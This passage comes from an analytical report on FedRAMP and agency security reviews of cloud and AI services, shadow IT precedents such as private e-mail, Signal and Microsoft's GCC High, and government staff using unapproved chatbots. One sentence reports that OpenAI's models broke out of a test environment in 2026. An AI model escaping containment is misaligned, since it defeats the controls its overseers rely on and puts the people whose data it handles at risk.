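Authorizing officials have little to gain from approving a service quickly. They can be blamed if it leaks data, while the harm from a six-month wait falls on employees who go without the tool and is hard to measure. This explanation is inferred from how the job is set up, not documented. Staffing problems would slow approvals even if nobody feared blame. GAO found short-staffed agencies, and one provider told it that frequent turnover among authorizing officials caused delays because each new official had to learn the case.

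An agency that sponsors a service pays for work that other agencies reuse. In April 2023 FedRAMP had 300 authorized services, and GAO counted 1,478 uses of them by the 24 largest agencies, or about five per service. If five agencies split VA's average sponsorship cost of $380,000, each would pay $76,000. In practice, the sponsor pays for the initial review and the others do only their own, smaller part. Each agency is therefore better off if another goes first, and several sponsor nothing, according to the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another trade group. At $380,000 each, VA's 27 sponsorships would have cost it about $10 million over three years, roughly FedRAMP's budget for 2026.

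Reuse also works less well than the law intends. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said at a September 2025 event that he still had to put the presumption of adequacy into practice. In December, Waterman told FedRAMP's board that most agencies had not met a legal requirement to update their security policies. He blamed FedRAMP for not giving them a clear starting point.

Political leaders have the opposite incentive, because they can announce a new deal or a large number of users immediately. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, ProPublica reporter Dudley (2026) finds the Trump administration's language on AI nearly identical to the Obama administration's on cloud computing.

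In December 2025, FedRAMP (2025) published Waterman's letter to the board, which said that OMB expected agencies across government to adopt AI chatbots rapidly. In the accompanying post, FedRAMP promised the first AI certifications in January, "legitimizing the use of these heavily discounted, available services". By then GSA had been offering ChatGPT Enterprise for four months. FedRAMP was treating its review as a way to legitimize a purchase that agencies could already make, although by law the review is supposed to inform the decision to use a service.

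### Is some of the delay useful?

A security review is supposed to delay some products. In July 2026, Waterman argued that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Some companies had objected that they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. If a review keeps such a company out until it can fix them that quickly, the delay protects the agency's data.

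This defence works only for delays in which somebody examined or improved the product. The documented ones can be sorted on that basis.

| Delay | What happened during it | Finding or queueing? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a sponsor | Nobody reviewed the product for the government | Queueing |
| Months without an answer from the Joint Authorization Board | One provider could not learn the status of its package | Queueing |
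| Turnover of authorizing officials | New officials learned what their predecessors knew | Queueing |
| The 2025 shutdown | FedRAMP could not meet providers | Queueing |
| Incomplete documents | Agencies explained the process and waited for missing evidence | Some of each |
| Changes to encryption | Providers altered the product to meet a federal standard | Finding |
| Weak packages in the first 20x pilot | FedRAMP judged many of them "not good enough" | Mostly finding |

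The last two rows are the defenders' best evidence, but a change made to satisfy a federal standard does not prove the product was unsafe before. FedRAMP also admitted that it had given the pilot's participants minimal guidance, so some may have submitted weak packages because they were confused about what it wanted.

The clearing of the Rev5 backlog is the closest thing to an experiment on whether longer reviews protect agencies. Final review fell from over a year to under 30 days, which could have reduced protection if the longer reviews had been catching serious flaws. FedRAMP's account doesn't include the number of flaws reviewers found before and after the change, so this remains possible. But with 90 packages and capacity for 50 a year, the queue alone could produce a wait of nearly two years, so most of the time FedRAMP cut was probably time spent waiting.

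Waiting can still help an agency, because other customers may discover a product's problems first. An agency that waited until late July 2026 would have learned, before giving OpenAI's models any data, that they had broken out of a test environment. But a queue delays sound products as long as unsound ones, and waiting protects an agency's data only if employees don't put it into the same tool through private accounts in the meantime.

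## What happened when earlier technology was used before it was approved?

Government employees worked around their official tools long before chatbots existed, often because those tools could not do something the job required. IT departments call this *shadow IT*. When officials used private e-mail and messaging apps, the government lost records and sometimes exposed secrets. Agencies also came to depend on cloud products before FedRAMP had finished reviewing them, which made those products harder to reject.

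### Private e-mail at the State Department

When Colin Powell became secretary of state in 2001, the State Department's e-mail system reached only its own staff, by his account. Technicians installed a private line in his office so that he could write to people outside the department from a personal account. He kept no copies of the messages.

Hillary Clinton, secretary of state from 2009 to 2013, wanted to read her e-mail on a BlackBerry. The National Security Agency turned down her staff's request for a secure BlackBerry like President Obama's, and she handled her official e-mail through a private server at her home. She later said that carrying one device had been more convenient.

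Almost two years after leaving office, Clinton gave the State Department about 30,000 work emails. The FBI later found several thousand more that the department had not received. The FBI reported that 110 of the 30,000 contained information classified at the time. It found no direct evidence that hackers had reached her private email server, but could not rule it out.

Congress changed the rules in November 2014, a few months before the public learned of Hillary Clinton's private email server. Federal officials may still use a personal account for work, but they must either copy each message to an official account when they send it or forward it to one within 20 days. This preserves the record but doesn't secure the messages, and it relies on the officials who chose to use private accounts to remember to make the copies.

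### Signal and TeleMessage

In March 2025, Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser, set up a group chat on Signal, a free encrypted messaging app, to discuss air strikes in Yemen. He added the editor of *The Atlantic* by mistake. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, posted the timing of the strikes in the chat before they happened.

Signal gave officials from several agencies a quick, encrypted group chat on their phones. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had recommended encrypted messaging apps to senior officials in December 2024, after Chinese hackers got into US telephone networks. But encryption protects a message only on its way to the recipients, so it doesn't stop a recipient who shouldn't be in the chat from reading it.

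Some of the messages were also set to delete automatically after one or four weeks. When a federal judge ordered agencies to preserve the chat, the CIA reported finding no substantive messages on its director's phone. The 2014 law already covered messaging apps as well as e-mail. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that Hegseth had also broken defense rules by using Signal on a personal phone for official business.

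TeleMessage's modified version of Signal was supposed to solve the records problem by sending a copy of every message to an archive. But the copies passed through the company's servers in readable form. A photographer captured Waltz using the app at a cabinet meeting on 30 April 2025, and within days a hacker had taken messages and officials' contact details. Customs and Border Protection stopped using the app, and CISA gave civilian agencies three weeks to fix the flaw or drop the product.

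TeleMessage had no FedRAMP authorization. Reviewers might have missed the flaw, but a FedRAMP review does cover where a service encrypts and decrypts data, and examining that would have exposed it.

### Cloud services outside FedRAMP

OMB gave agencies until June 2014 to bring their existing cloud services into FedRAMP. In a survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of the 24 largest agencies reported using services that had not been through the programme. One agency used 90 such services, and the other 14 used a combined 157.

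Two agencies told GAO that they could not find an authorized provider that met their needs. An official at a third said compliance was too expensive for providers, who would not attempt it without enough federal customers. Another agency had authorized a service itself because the provider was taking so long to get through FedRAMP. That agency had at least made a decision about the risk, so the 247 services can't all be treated as shadow IT.

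Some agencies had not completed their own authorization paperwork either. GAO examined selected systems at four agencies and told the Environmental Protection Agency, USAID and part of HHS to write letters authorizing the cloud services these systems used. FedRAMP needs copies of these letters to know which agencies to warn when a provider has a security incident.

For its January 2024 report, GAO instead analysed what agencies had told OMB about their cloud services for October to December 2022. Nine agencies reported using services without FedRAMP authorization, and 14 reported using only authorized ones. The nine included GSA, which runs FedRAMP. The others were NASA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Science Foundation, HHS, the Department of Energy, and the Department of the Interior. The Department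 of Defense was not in the data because it reports separately.

GAO looked for obvious errors in the data and interviewed officials, but did not verify what the agencies reported. It considered the data reliable enough to count agencies but not services. Some agencies reported implausible totals, and others did not name the services they used, so OMB could not check whether FedRAMP had authorized those services.

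The count of nine agencies using unauthorized services is probably too low. VA and the Treasury are not among the nine, so both must be among the 14 that told OMB they used only authorized services. Yet both told GAO, in its separate questionnaire to six agencies, that they had used unauthorized ones, though the questionnaire may have covered a different period. Their reasons included that some services were built for their specific needs and that they had been using others since before FedRAMP existed.

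The drop from 15 agencies to nine is also weak evidence of progress. GAO designed the 2019 survey so that nobody could trace an answer to a particular agency, while the later figures came from reports to OMB, the office that sets the rule.

GAO was concerned that OMB could not tell whether these services met federal security requirements, though it did not attribute a particular breach to them. In 2019 it had recommended that OMB monitor compliance. In September 2023 OMB and GSA drew up a procedure that would require agencies to start the FedRAMP process for any unauthorized service they used, but they had not fully carried it out by January 2024. GAO kept the 2019 recommendation open after an update from OMB in March 2024. It has closed all three recommendations from its 2024 report, but none of those dealt with monitoring.

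### Microsoft's GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data, with e-mail, Teams and many other services. This account of its history relies mainly on *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), a ProPublica investigation based on internal documents and interviews with people involved in the review.

The Department of Justice was the first agency to approve GCC High. Its deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, approved the product in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft had examined it and the department had done its own evaluation. The department soon deployed it to all its staff. The agency-only approval was lawful, and it put GCC High on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process". FedRAMP received the package in April 2020.

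FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show each step that data takes between servers and where the service encrypts it. Microsoft objected that drawing them for every service was too difficult. The reviewers then asked for diagrams of just one service, the e-mail platform Exchange Online, to test whether the company could supply the detail. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail it wanted. Former reviewers told Dudley and Burke that Amazon and Google routinely provided such diagrams.

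In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft it would have to start again. A few months earlier, Chinese hackers had stolen officials' e-mails from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized, and Conrad believed the White House would support a firm decision. His staff had held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft and spent 480 hours on GCC High over three and a half years. That averages about 11 hours a month, so one side was waiting for the other most of the time.

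According to a Justice official, Microsoft's liaison, John Bergin, urged the department, a Microsoft customer, to use its influence with FedRAMP. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of Justice and the assessor, and Rogers backed him. Without FedRAMP's approval, Rogers would have been the official answerable for a serious breach. Her department also could not easily leave GCC High, which it considered an improvement on its old data centres.

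By mid-2024 the product had spread to other agencies, which took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. Dudley and Burke do not say how many agencies used it. Microsoft had also sold it to defense contractors, including Boeing, that had to use cloud products meeting FedRAMP's standards. Some contractors worried that they were breaking their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the stalemate.

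Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director that summer and restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, where it found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

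FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The team explained in its summary that not issuing an authorization "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." FedRAMP attached conditions for continued oversight and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report.

### What Microsoft and FedRAMP replied

Bergin blamed FedRAMP for the failed diagrams, saying it had no standard for drawing them. FedRAMP did have a template describing the expected detail, which weakens his claim, although the template may still have left room for argument. A Microsoft spokesperson told ProPublica that the company had found other ways to share the information, had never received the team's critical findings, and had met the conditions of the authorization. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning".

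Lorimer (2026), a corporate vice president at Microsoft, responded for the company in *Built on Trust* on the day the investigation appeared, calling the reporting flawed and the review exhaustive. He explained that unresolved items had gone into formal plans for later correction, which is standard practice. Dudley and Burke agree that conditional authorizations were common, but they object that FedRAMP granted this one when reviewers had examined only a small part of the product and found serious problems there. Lorimer does not address those findings.

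GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. The approval is hard to defend even on that view, because the team had concluded that the gaps would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions". The best defence is that agencies could read in the cover report how much was missing, and those that did could at least have kept their most sensitive files elsewhere.

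Dudley and Burke do not report a breach of GCC High. But in 2025 Justice officials learned from an earlier ProPublica investigation that Microsoft was using engineers in China to service its government systems, including GCC High. The department barred non-US citizens from such work unless it had granted a waiver. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020, but acknowledges that the security plan it submitted did not mention them. Microsoft has since ended the practice. The missing diagrams would probably not have revealed it, since they show where data goes rather than who maintains the servers.

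### Why use weakens the reviewer

A reviewer can reach a different decision about the same product once agencies depend on it, even without outside pressure. Suppose a product is worth $1 million more to an agency than the next best one, and its security flaws will cost the agency $3 million on average. If the agency has not adopted the product yet, the reviewer should refuse it, because refusing costs the agency $1 million and avoids a $3 million loss. But if the agency has already moved its e-mail and files into the product, and moving them out would cost $5 million, the reviewer should approve it, because refusing would now cost $6 million and still avoid only $3 million.

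Let *B* be the product's advantage over the alternative, *L* the expected loss from its flaws, and *S* the cost of switching away. The reviewer should refuse the product if *L* is greater than *B* before agencies adopt it, but only if *L* is greater than *B* + *S* afterward. If *L* falls between *B* and *B* + *S*, the product passes review only because agencies started using it first.

The number of agencies doesn't change this calculation, because with ten agencies, both the losses and the costs are ten times as large. It does affect the politics, because agencies would immediately blame FedRAMP for the cost of switching, which is certain, whereas a breach might never happen. Each new customer is also another potential ally for the supplier, as the Justice Department was for Microsoft.

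A supplier that expects to be approved eventually has less reason to hand over evidence. FedRAMP's main way of getting the diagrams was to threaten to refuse authorization. It did refuse in October 2023, but it authorized the product 14 months later without the diagrams. Bergin complained that the delay was holding back Microsoft's sales, but the company could keep selling in the meantime, which it could not have done if agencies had needed FedRAMP's approval before using the product.

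The older FedRAMP process made this problem worse because the sponsoring agency usually had a stake in the result by the time FedRAMP's own review began.

Dependence on GCC High was one of several reasons for the approval. ProPublica also found that FedRAMP lacked the resources to continue the review, and Rogers kept pressing for a decision. But the team's own summary mentions the existing users, which is unusually direct evidence that they influenced the outcome.

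Conditions on an approval can make up for a weak review only if somebody enforces them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the eight systems and did not always review the security reports that providers sent them. GAO's sample was too small to represent the whole government, but FedRAMP was relying on this kind of oversight when it approved GCC High.

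### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Using a private chatbot account for government work resembles using Clinton's server or the Signal chat. In all three cases, an employee uses a tool that works better than the official one, and the government may have no record of what was said. TeleMessage shows that adding a missing feature, such as an archive, does not make a consumer product safe for government work.

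The case of ChatGPT Enterprise most resembles that of GCC High in the order of events. GSA offered ChatGPT Enterprise to every agency before FedRAMP began its review, and FedRAMP later promised certifications that would legitimize the use of such services. Because this promise was public, refusing certification would have been embarrassing even if no agency yet depended on the product. FedRAMP also had fewer staff in 2025 than when it gave in and approved GCC High.

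But the delay was much shorter for ChatGPT Enterprise, which got its first certification 156 days after the one-dollar deal. GCC High was in use for nearly five years before its authorization. There is also no public evidence that reviewers had serious doubts about ChatGPT Enterprise and approved it because agencies were already using it, and the dates alone are not enough to establish this.

Chatbots should also be easier to refuse. Staff who use one to draft memos can move to a competitor without first moving years of e-mail and files, so *S* is small. If the competitor is nearly as good, *B* is small too. Agencies also have more certified products to choose from. In November 2026, Will reported that the AI company Perplexity had become the first to get a Class C certification under the full 20x process. Customs and Border Protection was able to drop TeleMessage within days, probably because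 a messaging app is easy to replace.

This advantage shrinks as agencies build a chatbot into their work. The pensions agency could drop Quill in an afternoon if it only used it to polish letters. But if Quill also searched the agency's case files and fed its drafts into the payment system, the agency would have to rebuild those connections before it could stop using it, and an unfavourable review would be much less welcome.

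## What do public employees do when no AI tool is approved?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and during 2023 US agencies had to decide what staff could do with a public website the government had neither bought nor reviewed. Some blocked it, some allowed it for public information only, and some made exceptions for individual employees. These rules worked best on office computers, because an agency could not block a website on an employee's own phone. On either device, it usually could not see what the employee typed.

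### Blocks, permissions and exceptions

FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?* describes the early rules of 18 civilian agencies. The Department of Agriculture, one of the strictest, rated ChatGPT's risk as "high" in March 2023. In October it told employees and contractors not to use generative AI for official work or on government equipment, and it set up a board to review proposed uses. The Environmental Protection Agency banned the tools in May 2023, but employees with "compelling" uses could ask a security officer for an exception. The Department of Energy also made exceptions to a temporary block.

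Other agencies let staff use the tools but restricted what data they could enter. Staff at the Department of the Interior could not enter non-public information until the department had authorized the system, which nearly restates the ATO requirement. The State Department allowed generative AI with unclassified information, which includes much non-public information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 discouraged outright bans and told agencies to limit access where necessary.

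Three agencies show how far these positions later moved.

| Agency | Early rule | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security (DHS) | October 2023: four commercial tools, for public information only, after approval and training | May 2025: no commercial tools, only government chatbots |
| GSA | June 2023: blocked on government devices, with controlled access for research and non-sensitive uses | August 2025: announced the one-dollar ChatGPT deal for all agencies |
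| Health and Human Services (HHS) | No tool excluded department-wide, but some of its agencies set limits | July 2026: several OpenAI models available to all staff |

DHS initially encouraged staff to use commercial tools responsibly, in a memo its chief information officer issued on 24 October 2023, MeriTalk reported. The department conditionally approved ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. In December 2024 it launched its own chatbot, DHSChat, for about 19,000 headquarters employees and pilot users in ten of its agencies, according to *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024). Staff could put more sensitive data into DHSChat than into the commercial tools.

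Five months later, DHS abruptly cut off the commercial tools because it suspected workers of using them with sensitive data, according to *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*, a Reuters report republished by InnovationAus. In June 2025, the Coast Guard, which is part of DHS, told its members to use DHSChat or one of two military chatbots instead (Murray, 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*).

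GSA kept its 2023 policy private, but Federal News Network obtained the three-page letter, which the agency's chief information officer signed on 9 June. Twenty-six months later, GSA was offering the whole government one of the chatbots it had blocked, for a dollar. Some changes had causes other than security. TechRadar reported that HHS dropped Claude after the president told agencies to cancel Anthropic's contracts, and that it urged staff to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead.

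### How common is unapproved use?

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) is the most independent recent survey. Its researchers are mainly at the Alan Turing Institute in London. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) gives figures for public employees from Gallup, a polling company that tracks how often Americans use AI at work.

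The other surveys come from companies with something to sell. Google sponsored Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which sells software to government offices, published Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026). The consultancy KPMG in Canada (2025) surveyed public servants and used the results to argue for stronger governance and training.

| Survey | Who answered | Question, in substance | Result |
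|---|---|---|---|
| Esnaashari and colleagues | 950 US public workers, March 2025 | Do you use generative AI at work? Has your organisation adopted AI? | 70% had used it; 32% said their organisation had adopted AI |
| Makridis | US public employees, late 2025 | How often do you use AI at work? | 43% at least a few times a year |
| Butler | Government professionals, 2026 report | Do you use AI tools your organisation has not sanctioned? | About 27% |
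| Public First | 3,335 public servants in ten countries, published February 2026 | Do you use personal logins? Do you use AI without your manager knowing? | 64% and 70% of *enthusiastic* AI users in workplaces with poor access to tools |
| KPMG in Canada | Canadian public servants who use AI at work, 2025 | Do you rely on publicly available tools? | 50% |

Based on the Turing researchers' two US figures, at least 38% of respondents had used generative AI without reporting that their organisation had adopted any AI. These respondents were not necessarily breaking a rule, since an agency may let staff use public chatbots for published material without having "adopted" anything.

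The 70% is also probably too high for the whole workforce. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and they warn that its users may be keener on technology than most. More than half a year later, Gallup found 43%, although it asked about current use, while the Prolific figure appears to include people who had tried generative AI and stopped. Only 19% of the American respondents (about 180 people) worked for the federal government, and 39% worked in education. Among those in legislation and governance, 68% had used some kind of AI and 31% said their organisation had adopted it.

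Butler's figure of 27% is the most direct measure of unapproved AI use among government staff, but she doesn't give the exact survey question or the number of government respondents. The figure for all professions was 34%.

The widely quoted 64% and 70% from Public First call for more caution. They describe only enthusiastic users in workplaces that scored low on "enablement". That score depends partly on whether workers use workplace tools or "personal or shadow systems", so people who used personal accounts helped put their own workplaces in the low group. Kiteworks' *Shadow AI Crisis*, a blog post from a company that sells data-security software, omits the word "enthusiastic" in its key takeaways and applies both figures to all public servants in agencies that have not provided approved tools.

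Employees may also hide their AI use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people across all sectors, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Some of them presumably hide it from surveys too. Surveys can also overcount unapproved use, because employees who don't know the policy can't reliably say whether a tool is sanctioned. More than a third of the 301 Americans in the Google-sponsored survey did not know whether their organisation had a formal AI policy, according to Kiteworks.

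None of these results show what employees entered into the tools. An employee who asks a public chatbot to shorten a press release can give the same survey answers as one who uploads a tax file.

### A child protection office in Victoria

Computer logs avoid some of these problems. The best public example is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria. It found that a worker at the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing had used ChatGPT to help write a court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The father had reportedly used a doll for sexual purposes, but the court report listed it among "age-appropriate toys" and treated it as a strength of the parents' care. A legal officer noticed problems with the report, and the error did not change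 the outcome of the case.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other details, because colleagues had seen the worker do so in demonstrations and because removing and restoring every name would have defeated the purpose of saving time. Neither OVIC nor the department could check directly, because the conversation was in the worker's own account.

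The department then searched its logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website on a work device. The chief information officer e-mailed them all to ask for examples of safe and constructive use, and ten replied.

The 13% figure is more reliable than a survey result, but it excludes use on personal phones and includes anyone who opened the site once out of curiosity. Senior staff reviewed 796 cases the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT use in 100. The reviewers often could not tell AI writing from ordinary poor work, and they sometimes disagreed. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026.

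### Where a pasted letter goes

Suppose a caseworker at a US agency pastes a claimant's letter into a personal ChatGPT account. A paid personal subscription counts as a consumer account too. OpenAI's usual consumer terms and US law lead to roughly the following:

1. Disclosure: the text leaves the agency's control and reaches OpenAI's servers. Under Victorian privacy rules, OVIC's *Use of personal information with publicly available Generative AI tools* (2025) warns, this may amount to disclosing the information to the company. The agency's logs may record a visit to the website, but ordinary browsing logs do not include the letter.
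2. Retention: the conversation stays in the caseworker's history until she deletes it. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. If she leaves the agency, she keeps the account.
3. Training: OpenAI may use the conversation to train later models unless she has switched that setting off. Training does not put the letter in a file that other users can open. Models do sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on, especially repeated ones, so the chance that a single letter resurfaces is small but hard to rule out.
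4. Human review: OpenAI's staff or contractors may read conversations, for example when they investigate abuse or a legal matter.
5. Legal discovery: a court can order OpenAI or the caseworker to hand over the conversation. In May 2025 a judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case told OpenAI to keep consumer chats that users had deleted. The order applied to new chats until late September.
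6. The missing record: what an employee writes for agency business can be a federal record no matter whose account holds it. If the agency has no copy, it can't produce the conversation for a court or a freedom of information request.

Officials must copy messages from private accounts within 20 days, but this rule may not apply to chatbots. It covers systems that people use to communicate with each other, and a chatbot is arguably not one. The general duty to preserve federal records still applies, but it only works if somebody knows that the record exists.

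An enterprise account changes most of these steps, though the text still goes to OpenAI. The company does not train on enterprise conversations by default. The agency controls the accounts, even after an employee leaves. It also sets how long the service keeps conversations and can export them for a lawsuit or an archive. The 2025 court order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's staff may still see conversations in limited circumstances, and the agency still needs an ATO.

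### The CISA uploads

Politico reported the best-known American incident on 27 January 2026. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, had reportedly uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The report, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *CISA Acting Director Reportedly Uploaded Sensitive Government Documents to Public ChatGPT Instance* (2026), relied on four anonymous DHS officials. They said that none of the files were classified, but that some were marked "for official use only", which means the government considers them sensitive and does not intend to release them.

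He had permission to use the tool. Three of the officials said he asked CISA's information office for special access soon after he arrived in May 2025, when DHS was blocking ChatGPT for other employees. CISA's spokeswoman confirmed that he "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and called the use short-term and limited. She did not say whether the permission covered documents marked for official use only. DHS's earlier rules had limited commercial chatbots to public information, so permission to use such documents would have been unusually broad.

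The officials said that CISA's security sensors flagged the uploads in August, with several warnings in the first week. But CISA said that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Both dates fall within the months when OpenAI had to keep deleted consumer chats. If he used an ordinary consumer account, deleting the conversation would probably not have erased OpenAI's copy.

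Senior DHS officials reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security, according to two of Politico's sources, but the outcome is not public. On 5 February, Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala for the documents, the full review and an explanation of whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files, all by 19 February. No answer appears to have been published. Later that month, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters and praised his work. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) links the move to wider doubts about his qualifications, including a failed polygraph test that DHS called "unsanctioned".

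According to the officials, the sensors detected the uploads. They could do so because the files passed through a network that CISA monitored. Uploads from a home laptop would probably not have triggered an alert.

The Dutch city of Eindhoven searched for data leaks and found one. According to *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026), employees had uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI tools out of ignorance and convenience rather than malice. A 30-day sample from autumn 2025 included youth-care records and CVs, according to a blog post by Lintermans. The Dutch privacy regulator had already advised that entering personal data into a chatbot against an employer's rules counts as a data breach, and had given customer questions and long files as typical uses of chatbots (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). Eindhoven reported the leak to the regulator, then blocked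 public AI sites, allowed only Microsoft's Copilot inside its own systems, and asked OpenAI to delete the files.

### Does an approved tool reduce unapproved use?

Many vendors and some researchers argue that employees use private accounts because they lack a good official tool, and that a ban without a replacement only leads them to hide it. This is plausible. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of English local government, interviewees described council staff using ChatGPT "secretly" and entering sensitive case notes, even though national guidance had told civil servants never to do so.

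There is very little before-and-after evidence on whether staff use public chatbots less once their agency launches its own. A convincing test would count visits to public chatbots for several months before and after the launch, and compare offices that got the new tool early with offices that got it late. It would also have to ask staff about chatbot use on their phones, since a fall in office traffic could mean that people had switched devices. No agency seems to have published such a comparison.

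DHS comes closest to a test of whether an approved tool reduces the use of unapproved ones, and its experience gives that claim little support. Headquarters staff had DHSChat, the department's own chatbot, from December 2024, yet by May 2025 the department suspected workers of putting sensitive data into commercial tools. Gottumukkala asked for ChatGPT at about that time. But DHSChat had not reached everyone. The Coast Guard got full access only around June, so the workers under suspicion may have had no internal tool. DHS also published no count of misuse from before the launch, so misuse could have fallen sharply and still been common enough to alarm officials.

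Surveys show that workers use public AI tools alongside official ones. In the 48,000-person study that *Detecting Shadow AI* cites, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* reaches a similar conclusion about government, and cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which 72% of federal respondents said their agency had made an AI tool available. One reason may be the quality of the official tools. TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*, which covers a survey of office workers by the software company PagerDuty, reports that employers were providing AI tools, but not the ones workers wanted.

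An official chatbot may replace only part of employees' private use if it is slower or less capable than the one on their phones. Better evidence about blocking may eventually come from Victoria, where OVIC required the department to report four times between March 2025 and September 2026 on how well its controls were working. Those reports could show whether child protection staff still reached public chatbots from office computers, but probably not whether they had moved to their phones.

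## How do agencies deploy AI before FedRAMP has certified it?

An agency can give its staff an official chatbot without waiting for FedRAMP. It can review the product itself, start from another agency's review, rent the model from a cloud company that already holds a certification, or use a chat platform built by the government. The agency's own authorizing official must sign off in every case, but the evidence available to that official varies widely.

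### The agency's own ATO

An agency working alone follows much the same steps as the pensions agency did with Quill. But because there is no FedRAMP package, the security team has to get evidence from the provider about its servers and judge it without the presumption of adequacy.

*FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026), from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), tells cloud companies that have won a contract to prepare, at minimum, a security assessment report, diagrams of the system and its data flows, an inventory of assets, and vulnerability scans. A company in the FedRAMP 20x process must also report its progress on the Key Security Indicators, the measurable outcomes that 20x uses in place of long written descriptions. The memo refers to a companion document called "Authorization to Operate (ATO) in 60 Days", so VA evidently hopes to finish a review in about two months.

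VA's request for data flow diagrams is useful, since FedRAMP's reviewers failed to get them from Microsoft for GCC High. But nothing on VA's list is specific to AI, so a team could collect every item for a chatbot without testing how the model behaves.

OMB also wanted a formal way to run trials, so M-24-15, as published by FedRAMP, directed the programme to create temporary authorizations that would let agencies pilot a new cloud service for up to twelve months. The authorization would then lapse unless the provider was working towards a full one. The 2026 rules put a similar limit on Class A, the entry-level certification. FedRAMP says an agency "should not" authorize a Class A service for longer than a year unless the provider is seeking a higher class. The phrase "should not" leaves some room for exceptions.

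### HHS gives ChatGPT to everyone

HHS planned its own approval of ChatGPT within weeks of the one-dollar deal. HHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2025), a form that records what personal data a system handles, rates ChatGPT as a Moderate system for use in all HHS divisions. The form appears to list the system as not yet having an ATO, and gives 29 August 2025, the day HHS completed the form, as the actual or planned ATO date. That was 23 days after GSA announced the deal and four days before FedRAMP began its review.

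The privacy form went through four rounds of review on 28 and 29 August, and that speed may explain some odd passages. The form refers several times to administrators of "HHSGPT", a chatbot the department had piloted earlier, and seems to reuse text written for it. It also warns that ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs". OpenAI had ruled this out when it announced the deal in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). The warning is probably wrong, but HHS's privacy officials approved the form with it included.

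Under the form's rules, staff could not enter personal information, health records, procurement-sensitive information, internal deliberations or controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified material that a law or policy requires the government to protect. Soon afterwards, Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary, e-mailed all staff to say they could start using ChatGPT immediately. According to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*, the e-mail allowed "most internal data", including procurement-sensitive data and "routine non-sensitive personally identifiable information". It still excluded Social Security numbers, bank account numbers, classified information, export-controlled data and trade secrets.

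HHS may have changed its guidelines between the privacy review and the e-mail, which the form allows. If it did not, the e-mail invited staff to enter two kinds of data that the privacy reviewers had assumed they would not enter.

In March 2026, the Indian Health Service, an HHS agency, sent its staff a security newsletter about these tools. *AI Tools for HHS* (2026) again ruled out personally identifiable information. It also said that both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini ran in environments with a FedRAMP High authorization, which was almost certainly wrong for ChatGPT. OpenAI did not announce even a Moderate authorization until April, and the FedRAMP marketplace still listed the product at Class C in November. An employee who relied on the newsletter would have overestimated how much outside review ChatGPT had received.

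### Borrowing another agency's review

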